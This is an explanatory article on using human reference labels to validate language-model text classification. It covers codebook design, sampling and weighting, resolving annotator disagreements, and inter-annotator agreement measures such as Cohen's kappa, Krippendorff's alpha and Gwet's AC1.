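# Human labels as the standard for checking text classification by language models

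## What human reference labels are and why models are checked against them

Text classification means sorting texts into categories chosen in advance. A political scientist might sort a million tweets by whether they attack a candidate, and a company might sort its reviews into complaints and praise. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now do a good deal of this sorting. To find out whether a model does it well, researchers usually compare its labels with human reference labels, which are the labels people give to a sample of the same texts.

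Sentiment is the textbook case. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2019) describes a contest in which programs had to mark tweets as positive, neutral or negative. It was part of SemEval, a long-running series of contests for language software. "Apple releases a new update of its OS" is neutral. In a harder example, a football fan complains that it "doesn't feel normal at all" to have a "Saturday without Leeds United". The organisers gave this as an example of a weakly negative tweet on a five-point scale, so it would be negative on a three-category scale. They separately labelled the fan's attitude to the club as highly positive.

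### From a written instruction to a label

A language model can label such a tweet from a written instruction, called a prompt. At bottom the model is a predictor of the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare it to logistic regression, the usual statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, $h$, and holds an equally long list of weights, $w_i$, for every token $t_i$ in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the token a score, $s_i = w_i \cdot h$. The probability that $t_i$ comes next is

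$$P(t_i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

so the tokens whose weights fit the text best get most of the probability. If the prompt ends with a request to answer positive, neutral or negative, those three words should be by far the likeliest continuations, and the one that the model produces is the model label. Many newer models generate a stretch of reasoning first, by the same mechanism. In either case the output is a likely continuation, and as Fang and colleagues point out, a likely continuation need not be the correct label.

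A zero-shot prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples, and a few-shot prompt adds a few. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, used a very simple zero-shot procedure. They gave the model the instructions they had written for their human research assistants, added one tweet and asked for a label. They opened a new chat session for each tweet so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

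### What the labels are supposed to measure

An annotator, also called a coder in the social sciences, assigns categories to texts using the written definitions and rules in a codebook. Gilardi and colleagues wanted to find tweets relevant to content moderation, the process by which social media platforms screen users' posts. Under their codebook, a tweet about a platform's rules for flagging posts is relevant. A tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter has marked as disputed is irrelevant, because it was moderated but does not discuss moderation. The codebook has to include this distinction because annotators could not infer it from the word "relevant" alone.

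A codebook is based on a construct, which is the idea that the researcher wants to measure, such as sentiment or hostility. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) use the political scientists Adcock and Collier's distinction between the broad cluster of meanings around a word like "democracy" and the specific formulation that a study adopts. A codebook can only implement a specific formulation, so someone has to choose one.

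Many researchers who use language models do not define the concept they want to measure. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 papers in which researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 tasks. In 29 of these tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and never defined it. In one, they asked the model whether a post was offensive without saying what counts as offensive. The model then applies whatever definition it learned in training, which the researcher does not know.

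A reference label is a human label that a researcher checks a model against, and the sample of texts with these labels is the reference set. Much of the literature calls reference labels "gold labels" or "ground truth", but these terms suggest a certainty that human judgements don't always have.

The usefulness of a reference label depends on its reliability and validity. Labels are reliable if repeated or independent labelling gives the same result, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. The content-analysis theorist Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a text about a program for coding documents, that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely. But reliable labels can still be invalid. For example, counting how often "happy" occurs in a text gives the same answer every time, but it is a poor measure of whether the writer is happy.

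Two annotators, or an annotator and a model, can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* (Pita, 2026) recounts an experiment in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. The experimenters knew which pairs had later exchanged contact details. The model's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with the actual outcome at about 0.12. Both scored negation as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts. The experiment is a rare case in which human judgement could be compared with an outside fact, and agreement between the raters and the model was a poor guide to that fact. However, it is a single study, and the raters were predicting an event, not applying a codebook.

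### Labels for training and labels for checking

Human labels are used both to train classifiers and to check them. In training, a program processes thousands of labelled texts and adjusts itself until it reproduces the labels. Classifiers are usually checked on labelled texts that were not used in training. For overall sentiment in English, for example, the organisers of the 2017 Twitter contest supplied 50,333 labelled tweets for training, then scored the programs on 12,284 newly labelled tweets about different topics.

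A zero-shot model needs no labelled examples of the task, so the first use disappears. Human labels are then needed only for checking, and "reference label" refers to them only in that role. Fang and colleagues insist that researchers keep the reference set out of prompt examples, any further training of the model and its original training data. Otherwise the model may reproduce labels it has already been given, which would make its score too high.

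### How people became the standard

People compared readers' judgements of texts before any automatic method existed. Content analysis is the systematic categorising of newspapers, speeches and similar material. In 1942 Harold Lasswell, one of its founders, contrasted systematic description of texts with impressionistic description, in which readers state no criteria and do not compare their judgements with those of other trained people. According to the encyclopedia article *Content Analysis*, wartime work encouraged the method's use in other areas, and by 1952, when Bernard Berelson surveyed the field, its practitioners already had techniques for making classification more reliable.

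Trained coders are slow and expensive. Online marketplaces for small paid jobs, above all Amazon's Mechanical Turk, later gave researchers access to crowd workers, who were cheaper and on the whole less careful. *SemEval-2013 Task 2* (Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues, 2019) describes the first Twitter sentiment contest, for which five crowd workers labelled each message at three cents a job. The contestants mostly used those labels to train their programs. In the half that dealt with marked phrases, every system but one was fully supervised, meaning it learned from texts that people had labelled.

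Other automatic methods involved no learning. A sentiment dictionary is a list of positive and negative words, and the program counts how many of each a text contains. *Four Best Practices for Measuring News Sentiment Using 'Off-the-Shelf' Dictionaries* (Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2021) shows how crude this can be. Word order makes no difference, so "my cat is bad" and "bad my is cat" get the same score. One widely used dictionary lists "trump" as a positive word, as in one method trumping another. Many dictionaries come with advice to convert all text to lower case, so each mention of Donald Trump can make a news story's score more positive.

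In 2013 the political scientists Grimmer and Stewart, quoted by Nakamura and colleagues, wrote that automated text analysis relies on "insightful, but wrong" models of political text. Researchers saw such methods as rough approximations of what a human reader does, so the human reader was the obvious standard. They treated high agreement with people as accuracy and low agreement as a fault in the algorithm. For a long time, the evidence supported this view. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compared the methods then in use on Dutch economic headlines. Trained coders and crowd workers did best. Machine learning did worse than they did but clearly better than the dictionaries, none of which came close to acceptable performance.

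Researchers had a second reason to check software against human labels, one that does not depend on how crude the software is. Most constructs in social science cannot be looked up. A researcher can verify who wrote a text, and sometimes its genre, from outside records, but no record shows whether a tweet is hostile. Krippendorff's view, which Nakamura and colleagues adopt, is that readers bring meaning to a text rather than simply finding it in the words. If so, the judgement of competent readers is close to the only evidence there is about a text's sentiment.

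Researchers began using prompted models in this setting in 2023. Gilardi and colleagues ran GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 6,183 tweets and news articles, for tasks such as labeling relevance, topic and stance. The model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average and cost roughly a thirtieth as much. Two runs of the model gave the same label 91% of the time at the default randomness setting and 97% at a lower one. Pairs of trained annotators agreed 79% of the time, and pairs of crowd workers agreed 56% of the time.

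Accuracy here means agreement with trained annotators, who were political science students, and only on texts where both students had chosen the same label. The model therefore outperformed one group of people in the sense that it agreed more often with another group. The 97% measures only reliability, which is how often the model agrees with itself, and a model can be consistent while repeating the same mistake.

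Since then the practice has spread quickly, and *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) describes the open question as whether a researcher can know how much to trust the label on a given text. Researchers still most often address this by comparing the model with people. Of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, researchers checked the model against human data in 30 and reported no check of any kind in 8.

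### Models that grade other models

Developers of AI systems now use the same check on models that rate chatbot answers as social scientists use on models that label tweets. They want to know how often a chatbot's answers are toxic or unhelpful, but there are too many answers for people to rate, so a second model, called a judge, rates them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) describes the standard way to validate a judge. Several people rate each answer in a sample, the evaluator merges their ratings into one reference label per answer, and the judge passes if it agrees with those labels often enough.

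Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, ran this check on ten recent models, with 10 human ratings per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all the prompts and scales they tried, a model's average rating was only 0.11 points from the human average, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that figure. On single sentences, the models were off by an average of 0.37 points for sentiment. For toxicity, they were off by more than half a point in most set-ups, and the human raters also agreed less with one another.

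In another task, the judges were given the verified answers to difficult exam questions and had to decide whether other answers to them were right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff mostly did not use human labels here. When at least 90% of their 60 judge set-ups gave the same verdict, they used that verdict as the reference. This covered 553 of the 600 items, and they resolved the other 47 by hand. The average accuracy of 96.5% on this task therefore largely measures how often models agreed with other models. Other researchers often omit the human check altogether. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on language generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against people.

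### Three readings of a mismatch

Even when a researcher has done everything properly, the model label and the reference label for a tweet may differ. According to Nakamura and colleagues, the model may be wrong, the human label may be wrong, or the text and the coding rule may allow both labels.

Sarcasm provides easy examples of classification errors. *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (2019) includes the tweet "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday", which has the reference label negative. A model that labels the tweet positive is wrong because the thanks are sarcastic.

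Human labels can be wrong. For example, an Arabic tweet from the 2017 contest reads, in translation, "Refugees are facing difficulties". Rosenthal and colleagues told annotators that sentiment towards a topic must be an opinion about the topic itself, and that a bad event in the context does not count. Under these instructions, the tweet is weakly negative overall but neutral towards refugees. A hurried annotator could easily label it negative towards refugees, and a model that correctly answered neutral would then be marked wrong.

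The Leeds United tweet can illustrate the remaining case. If the prompt and the codebook ask only for "the sentiment", one reader will label the fan's gloomy Saturday and another the fan's love of the club, though neither has made a mistake. The organisers avoided this problem by asking two separate questions, but a researcher who has not foreseen the ambiguity will count the disagreement as an error by the model.

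An agreement score cannot separate these cases. If a model differs from the reference labels on 12 tweets out of 100, it scores 88% whether it missed 12 sarcastic jokes or the annotators made 12 slips. To find out which, someone has to recheck the 12 tweets against the codebook or collect more labels for them. When the software was a word list, researchers lost little by skipping this step and assuming the software was wrong. That assumption is harder to defend for current models. In the replications by Nakamura and colleagues, they agreed with attentive people about as often as those people agreed with each other. Fang and colleagues still consider a human-labelled subset essential for evaluating a model, but they acknowledge that even a carefully built one may contain errors, which then show up as disagreement with the model.

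## How a set of human reference labels is built

Researchers build reference sets in much the same order for any topic. They define the construct, write the codebook, choose the texts and annotators, and try out the codebook. Several people then label each text separately, and the researchers settle disagreements and withhold the finished set from the model until they test it. A decision at any of these steps can change what the model's score means.

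### Defining the construct

A category's name rarely determines what belongs in it. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) compared the definitions of "protest" in four codebooks for turning news reports into data on political events. ACE comes from a program for extracting information from text, ACLED is a hand-coded dataset on violence and protest, CAMEO is a scheme used for several machine-coded datasets, and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) tracks protests in the United States.

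| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "a large number" | three people | none implied | none |
| Violence by protesters | included | excluded | separate "riot" subclass | included |
| Online protest | probably excluded | excluded | not mentioned | included |
| Labour strike | included | excluded | subclass of protest | not coded |

The correct label for the sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" depends on which codebook the annotator uses. None of the four codebooks is more accurate than the others, because they serve different research questions. Halterman and Keith imagine a political scientist who suspects that large peaceful protests encourage people to vote against a semi-autocratic government. That researcher needs a definition of protest that excludes riots. If the codebook doesn't mention violence, even careful annotators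 will label riots as protests.

Halterman and Keith distinguish a stipulative definition, which a researcher writes for one study, from a bare category name or a dictionary entry. Human annotators used to push researchers towards stipulative definitions by asking awkward questions in the first rounds, such as whether strikes count as protests and how many people must be there. A model returns plausible labels when given only the word "protest", so the researcher can proceed without defining it. The 29 undefined tasks that Desai and colleagues found are what one would expect without annotators' questions.

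No codebook can cover every case, so researchers need a standard for when to stop adding to one. Halterman and Keith suggest stopping when specialists agree that the codebook covers every aspect that matters in deciding whether a text belongs to the category. They also propose a practical test, in which two experts label texts separately using only the codebook and should agree almost perfectly. They concede that neither standard is complete, and the practical test assumes that experts never misapply a rule.

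### Writing the rules down

A usable codebook entry contains more than a definition. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) sets out a format with the label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what does and doesn't belong, and positive and negative examples. The paper applies this format to an existing codebook on political violence in Pakistan, which defines a riot as a violent clash between two or more sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent, but excludes events where one of the groups is a state force. One of the negative examples is an angry mob that thrashed police officers who had raided a gambling den. Most English speakers would call that a riot, but under the exclusion rule it is a "violent political demonstration".

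Graded categories need the same treatment at every boundary, because an annotator given only a label such as "partially specific" would have to decide where the boundaries are. Fang and colleagues reproduce a rubric for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. Naming this Friday's tutorial and promising to read "all the materials" scores 1, because the student doesn't say which materials. Promising to read all five articles assigned on the course website scores 2.

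In sentiment work, a single instruction to annotators can greatly change what the labels measure. Financial PhraseBank, which Malo, Sinha and colleagues published in 2014, contains about 4,840 sentences from English-language news about companies listed in Helsinki. Annotators had to read each sentence as an investor would and decide whether the news might move the share price up, down or not at all. A warm sentence about a chairman's charity prize is therefore neutral, and a model that labels it positive is wrong even though it has recognised the tone correctly.

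CAMEO's developers reported that writing such rules took three to six people about six months. Much of the work on a codebook goes into cases that no one foresaw, so codebooks usually change during the pilot.

### Drawing the sample

The simplest sample is a random one, in which every text has the same chance of selection. Each category's share of the sample then estimates its share of the whole collection, and a model's score on the sample estimates its score on the rest. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) consider 100 to 200 documents typically enough to evaluate a model. That may be enough for common categories, but if 2% of tweets are hostile, a random sample of 200 will contain about four hostile ones, too few to judge how well a model finds hostility.

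Researchers therefore often enrich the sample by drawing more texts that are likely to belong to the rare category. Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the sample across categories for this reason. They also recommend sampling separately within subgroups that the researcher plans to compare, such as time periods. But an enriched sample no longer has the same mix of categories as the collection, and the researcher has to correct for that.

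Suppose a collection holds 100,000 tweets and a list of insults flags 5,000 of them. The researcher draws 250 flagged tweets and 250 unflagged ones. Annotators find 100 hostile tweets in the flagged half and 5 in the other. The raw share of hostile tweets is 105 out of 500, or 21%, which is far too high. Each flagged tweet in the sample stands for 20 tweets in the collection, and each unflagged one stands for 380. With those weights the estimate is

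$$\frac{100 \times 20 + 5 \times 380}{100{,}000} = 3.9\%$$

The weights matter just as much for the model's score. Suppose a model finds all 100 hostile tweets in the sample that contain an insult and misses the 5 that don't. It has found 95% of the hostile tweets in the sample, but in the collection it would find about 2,000 out of 3,900, or 51%. Weighting also magnifies labeling errors. Almost half of the estimated total comes from five tweets, so one annotator's mistake on an unflagged tweet changes the total by 380. A researcher who expects much hostility outside the word list should label more of the unflagged texts.

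GoEmotions, which Demszky and colleagues published in 2020, is a large dataset with a deliberately shaped sample. It contains 58,009 comments from the discussion site Reddit, labelled with 27 emotion categories plus neutral. The researchers trained a preliminary classifier on a pilot batch of 2,200 labelled comments and used its predictions to remove some comments expressing the most common emotions. They also limited how many comments could come from any single forum. This gave them usable numbers of comments expressing rarer emotions, but it means that the share of grief in GoEmotions, for example, can't be used to estimate how common grief is on Reddit.

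### Choosing annotators and trying out the codebook

Annotators may be experts, trained students or crowd workers, and the right choice depends on what they need to know to label the text. For Financial PhraseBank, Malo and colleagues used 16 people with a background in financial markets. Three were researchers and 13 were master's students, mostly in finance, accounting or economics. Five to eight of the 16 labelled each sentence. For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues used 82 raters, all native English speakers living in India, and gave each comment to three of them. If no two chose the same emotion, two more raters labelled the comment.

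Cheng and colleagues compared experts with crowd workers on text-labelling tasks from management research. Experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That makes expert labels more reliable, though not necessarily more valid. For some constructs, such as whether ordinary users find a post insulting, ordinary users are more suitable labellers than experts.

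Pay can also affect the labels. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) examined three datasets. In two of them, annotators earned money for agreeing with each other, and between two rounds of labelling they learned where they had disagreed. The paper cites evidence that this makes annotators more responsive to fine changes in the instructions. Paying for agreement gives annotators a reason to choose the label they expect a colleague to choose. This is useful when both follow the codebook closely, but less useful when both know of a convenient shortcut.

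Before the main labelling starts, the annotators try the codebook on a pilot batch and discuss what went wrong. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Annotates in NLP?* to create reference labels for a study of research papers. Their 12 annotators, who ranged from professors to master's students, labelled pilot papers, discussed them in group meetings and changed the categories as a result. Even deciding how many separate labelling tasks a paper contained was difficult. Cheng and colleagues also revised their guidelines in rounds, and models agreed better with people under the revised versions.

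After the pilot, the annotators should work alone. Two labels are separate pieces of evidence only if neither annotator knew the other's answer. If they sit together, or if both see a model's suggestion first, their agreement may show only that one of them deferred.

### Settling disagreements

Most reference sets need a single label per text, so researchers have to resolve disagreements between annotators, often by adjudication. Those who want to keep several readings skip this step. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had two people label each task and discuss their differences until they agreed. If they couldn't agree, a third annotator decided. Discussion can catch a mistake that a vote would preserve, such as one person overlooking a sentence, but the most senior or most stubborn annotator may end up choosing the label. It is also expensive. Labelling and adjudicating 72 tasks cost an estimated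 6,300 euros in staff time.

Voting is a cheaper way to settle disagreements between annotators. Malo and colleagues used it for Financial PhraseBank and released the data in versions with different minimum levels of agreement. The strictest version contains the 2,264 sentences on which all annotators agreed, a little under half of the total. For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues kept an emotion label if at least two of a comment's three or five raters had chosen it, which left 54,263 comments with a label. Only about 31% of all the comments had an emotion that three or more raters chose, so a label often reflects the choice of just two raters.

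Some researchers drop the texts on which people disagreed. Gilardi and colleagues did this when they measured ChatGPT's accuracy, and so did Çelebi and Penczynski. The remaining set is cleaner but probably easier, because texts that two people label differently tend to be ambiguous. A model's score on the unanimous sentences of Financial PhraseBank is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other half, where annotators disagreed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues removed hard cases earlier in the process, setting aside 20 of their 61 papers because the annotators could not agree on the number of tasks or the papers were too complicated.

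### Weighing annotators instead of counting them

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. Suppose two annotators are each right 60% of the time and a third is right 95% of the time. If the two less accurate annotators label a tweet positive and the more accurate one labels it negative, the tweet is still labeled positive.

Now compare how probable these three answers are under each possible truth, assuming that the annotators make their mistakes independently. If the tweet is positive, both weaker annotators were right and the strong one was wrong, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018. If it is negative, both weaker annotators were wrong and the strong one was right, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. With even prior odds, meaning that positive and negative tweets are equally common,

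$$P(\text{negative} \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{0.152}{0.152 + 0.018} \approx 0.89$$

So the lone dissenter is probably right. Eight of the weaker annotators would have to agree with each other to outweigh the strong one. The prior also matters. If nine tweets in ten were positive, the probability of negative would drop to 0.48, and the majority vote would be slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

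In a 1979 paper on observers' error rates, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate labellers' unknown accuracies without the true labels, which are what the researcher is trying to find. Their example was anaesthetists judging patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic. The method starts with estimates of the true labels, uses them to estimate the accuracies, uses the accuracies to improve the label estimates, and repeats until nothing changes. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation.

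In an invented example, annotators A, B and C label 100 tweets as positive or negative, and the two categories are equally common. All three agree on 58 tweets. A disagrees with the other two on 18, B on another 18, and C on the remaining 6.

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional truth. A and B then each have an accuracy of 82%, and C has 94%.
2. Use these accuracies to reconsider every tweet. On the six tweets where C stands alone, the probability that C is right comes out at 0.43. The majority is still ahead, but only just.
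3. Recompute the accuracies, counting each of those six tweets as 0.43 of a correct answer for C and 0.57 of one for A and B, and treating the other tweets in the same way. A and B drop to 79%, while C stays at 94%.
4. Reconsider the tweets with the new accuracies. The probability that C is right on the six tweets rises to 0.53, so the verdict has changed sides.

If the researcher continues, the figures settle at about 76% for A and B and 99% for C, and the probability that C is right on the six disputed tweets settles at 0.92.

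The calculation used only the pattern of agreement and no true labels. C agrees with A on 76 tweets and with B on 76, while A and B agree on only 64. If people err independently and do better than guessing, the person who agrees most with everybody else is the most accurate.

The full model is more detailed than this. It gives each annotator $k$ a table of probabilities $\pi^{(k)}_{jl}$, the chance that the annotator answers $l$ when the true category is $j$. With $p_j$ for the prevalence of category $j$ and $l_k$ for the answer that annotator $k$ gave,

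$$P(\text{true category} = j \mid \text{labels}) \propto p_j \prod_k \pi^{(k)}_{j\,l_k}$$

The table accounts for an annotator's habits as well as inaccuracy. An annotator who chooses "neutral" whenever a tweet is difficult will have high probabilities in the neutral column, so the model treats that person's "neutral" as weak evidence and their "negative" as strong evidence.

The method can go badly wrong when annotators' errors are not independent. Suppose A and B both learned in training that any tweet with "thanks" in it is positive. They will agree on every sarcastic thank-you, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence that they are accurate and lower its estimate of C's accuracy when C correctly labels the sarcasm. A majority vote would also mislabel those tweets, but it would not give C's labels less weight on other tweets. The method also needs a fair number of labels from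 each person, so it is poorly suited to crowd workers who label only ten tweets each. It also assumes that each text has one true category.

### Giving people and models the same codebook

The finished set must then be kept separate from both the model's training data and the researcher's development work. Texts from the pilot helped shape the codebook, so they are a poor test of anything that uses it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues kept all 61 of their candidate papers out of the large collection they later analysed. Cheng and colleagues formally state the general condition that, for a given codebook and set of annotators, the reference labels must not depend on which model or prompt is being evaluated. A researcher violates this condition by rereading only the texts where a favourite model's labels differ from the reference labels and correcting the reference labels there.

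There is less agreement about what instructions the model should receive. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith recommend giving experts and models the same complete codebook, because otherwise a mismatch may only reflect different rules. Cheng and colleagues argue that people work best from concise guidelines that don't exhaust their attention. Models, in their view, need exhaustive instructions that anticipate the edge cases, because unlike people they can't ask when something is unclear.

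For *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith tested whether models use a codebook's instructions. Their models were small and open, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On the codebook about Pakistan, their sectioned format raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.44 to 0.53, where the maximum is 1. When they removed parts of the codebook one after another, the model scored best with the full version. But once the clarifications and examples were gone, it scored higher with only the category name than with the name and its definition.

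When Halterman and Keith swapped the category names so that each definition appeared under the wrong name, the models' accuracy fell, which suggests that the models had been relying on the names. Mistral-7B also labeled a party's call for more education funding as welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. In their 2026 paper, Halterman and Keith warn that a very detailed codebook may lower accuracy, because models have trouble with long prompts and sometimes apply the meaning of a word they learned in training instead of the written definition.

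These experiments used models that are now old and were small even at the time. Çelebi and Penczynski returned to the question in spring 2026 with GPT 5.4, a small version of it, and two sizes of the open model Qwen 3.5. Their texts were messages that players wrote during economic games. In one task, the model had to tell promises from empty talk. In the other two, it had to use a technical scheme from game theory to judge how many steps of reasoning about the other players a message showed.

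On one of the game-theory tasks, GPT 5.4 matched the human labels 47% of the time with a one-line description and 81% with the full codebook. On promises, the full codebook made almost no difference (73% and 74%), presumably because the model could already identify promises without it. The large Qwen model's agreement with the human labels on promises even fell, from 71% to 66%, so the effect that Halterman and Keith noticed still occurs in large models. Adding the codebook's 21 worked examples raised the same model's agreement to 87%. With full codebooks and examples, GPT 5.4 scored between 82% and 88% across the three tasks.

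The smaller models also benefited from the category rules, but they did best with little or no background about the game. Çelebi and Penczynski found that GPT 5.4 did about as well with the raw human codebooks, which included payment details and software notes, as with a cleaned version. Researchers using a strong model therefore seem to lose little by giving it the annotators' codebook unedited. This may not hold more generally, because these codebooks were unusually precise, with formal theory behind the categories, and the reference labels covered only messages on which both annotators had agreed.

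A model can also help find problems in a draft codebook. Fusaroli (2026), in *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models*, describes a two-day workshop at Aarhus University in November 2026, where 17 participants used models to label conversational repair, the moments when speakers fix a misunderstanding. The transcripts were of children, some of them autistic, talking with their caregivers. Fusaroli calls a model that applies a codebook literally "a good sparring partner". Where the model disagrees with the experts, the cause may be an unwritten rule that they all followed, a gap in the scheme, or a case that can't be settled from the transcript.

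This partly makes up for the lack of questions from human coders, but only if someone reviews the disagreements. Fusaroli's evidence is the experience of one workshop, with no measured comparison against an ordinary pilot with human coders. Anyone who tries this should use pilot texts, because revising the codebook to resolve a model's disagreements on the reference set will inflate that model's score.

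### What published papers reveal about their labels

Readers can judge a reference set only if its makers describe how they built it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used their adjudicated labels in a study of such descriptions. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published from 2018 to 2025 in six leading language-processing venues for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "annotator". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the 1,995 papers they found and filled in a 26-entry form for each labelling task. The resulting data covers 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers, including rating machine-written text and sorting texts into categories.

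Gemini's form-filling was itself text annotation by a model, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked it against the 72 tasks that people had labelled. Gemini matched the adjudicated answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people working separately had matched each other (79.2%). Its agreement with the reference varied widely by question. It agreed on whether annotators had received training in 87.5% of tasks, but on their level of expertise in only 53.1%.

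| Detail of the labelling task | Share of tasks for which papers report it |
|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of texts labelled | 86.0% |
| Usable guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' command of the language | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

The figure for expertise is inflated because it includes 1,061 tasks that Gemini classed as needing no special knowledge. Papers describe an actual level of expertise for 1,245 tasks, or 47%. For about a third of all tasks, a reader can't find out how many people labelled each text.

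Gemini also found no explicit method of resolving disagreements between annotators for 2,030 tasks, or 76%. Some of those tasks had nothing to resolve because they used a single annotator or averaged scores on a scale, but that probably doesn't explain all of them. Where papers did give a method, the most common were majority vote (336 tasks) and discussion (128). Five tasks used votes weighted by the annotators' reliability or expertise, a family of methods that includes Dawid and Skene's.

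Crowd workers did the labelling in 47% of tasks from 2018 to 2021 and in 25% from 2022 to 2025, while the share done by students, experts, hired assistants and similar groups rose from 32% to 53%. Papers released usable guidelines for 20% of tasks in the earlier period and 40% in the later one. In 2022 the field's main association introduced a checklist to ask authors about such details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting afterwards. It had already been improving, and then it levelled off.

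A team may train its annotators carefully and not mention it, so a missing detail doesn't prove that the team skipped the step. The true rates of reporting may also be lower than these, because the search favoured papers that highlight their human labelling. Papers that present a new dataset describe their annotators and quality checks more fully than papers in which people judge a model's output, and this gap lasted all eight years.

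## Measuring agreement between annotators

When several people have labelled the same texts separately, a researcher can calculate how far their labels agree without needing true labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) compares more than a dozen measures of agreement for different kinds of labelling. Five of them matter most for sorting texts into categories.

Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. But people who pay no attention also agree some of the time. Two people who toss coins to choose between "hostile" and "not hostile" will agree on about half of the tweets. If each of them instead marks a random tenth of the tweets as hostile, they will agree on about 82%.

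### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that takes this into account:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the annotators achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

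Suppose annotators A and B read 100 tweets and decide whether each is hostile. Both say yes to 40 and no to 45. A alone says yes to 10, and B alone to 5. They agree on 85 tweets, so $P_o$ is 0.85. A said yes 50 times in all and B 45 times. If they had handed out those same labels at random, both would have said yes to 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the tweets and no to 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%. That makes $P_e$ 0.50, and

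$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70$$

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who label the same texts. Joseph Fleiss published a version for larger groups in 1971. If $n$ annotators label text $i$ and $n_{ij}$ of them choose category $j$, the agreement on that text is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

which is the share of pairs of annotators who agree. When two out of three people call a tweet hostile, one pair in three agrees, so $P_i$ is 1/3. The average over all texts gives $P_o$. For $P_e$, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels, took the share $p_j$ that falls into each category, and added up the squares, $\sum_j p_j^2$. The annotators need not be the same people from one text to the next, which suits crowd work, but every text must have the same number of labels.

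That condition often fails. The GoEmotions comments, for example, had three raters or five. Krippendorff's alpha can handle such gaps because it compares whatever labels each text happens to have:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two labels for the same text, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole pool. A text with only one label is excluded. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't.

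The distance can also reflect an order among the categories. On a five-point sentiment scale, "negative" is closer to "very negative" than "very positive" is, but plain kappa gives both disagreements the same weight. Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968 to account for such differences between two annotators. With quadratic weights, a one-step disagreement counts a sixteenth as much as a four-step one.

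*Clash of Languages* (2026) shows how much the choice of agreement measure matters. Two people rated 95 English passages on a five-level scale. They chose the same level 62.1% of the time and came within one level 89.5% of the time. Plain kappa was 0.44, while weighted kappa and ordinal alpha were both 0.60. Plain kappa alone would make the raters seem to disagree more than they did.

Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced in 2001, has the same form as kappa but a different $P_e$. With two categories, of which one receives a share $p$ of all labels,

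$$P_e = 2p(1-p)$$

Gwet reasons that only guessed labels can match by luck. If the labels divide evenly between the two categories, the formula allows for the possibility that annotators guessed every time, in which case half of their guesses would match. It allows for less guessing as the split becomes more uneven. A related coefficient, AC2, covers ordered categories.

| Measure | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered categories |
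|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | two, or an average over pairs | no | no |
| Cohen's kappa | two | no | in its weighted form |
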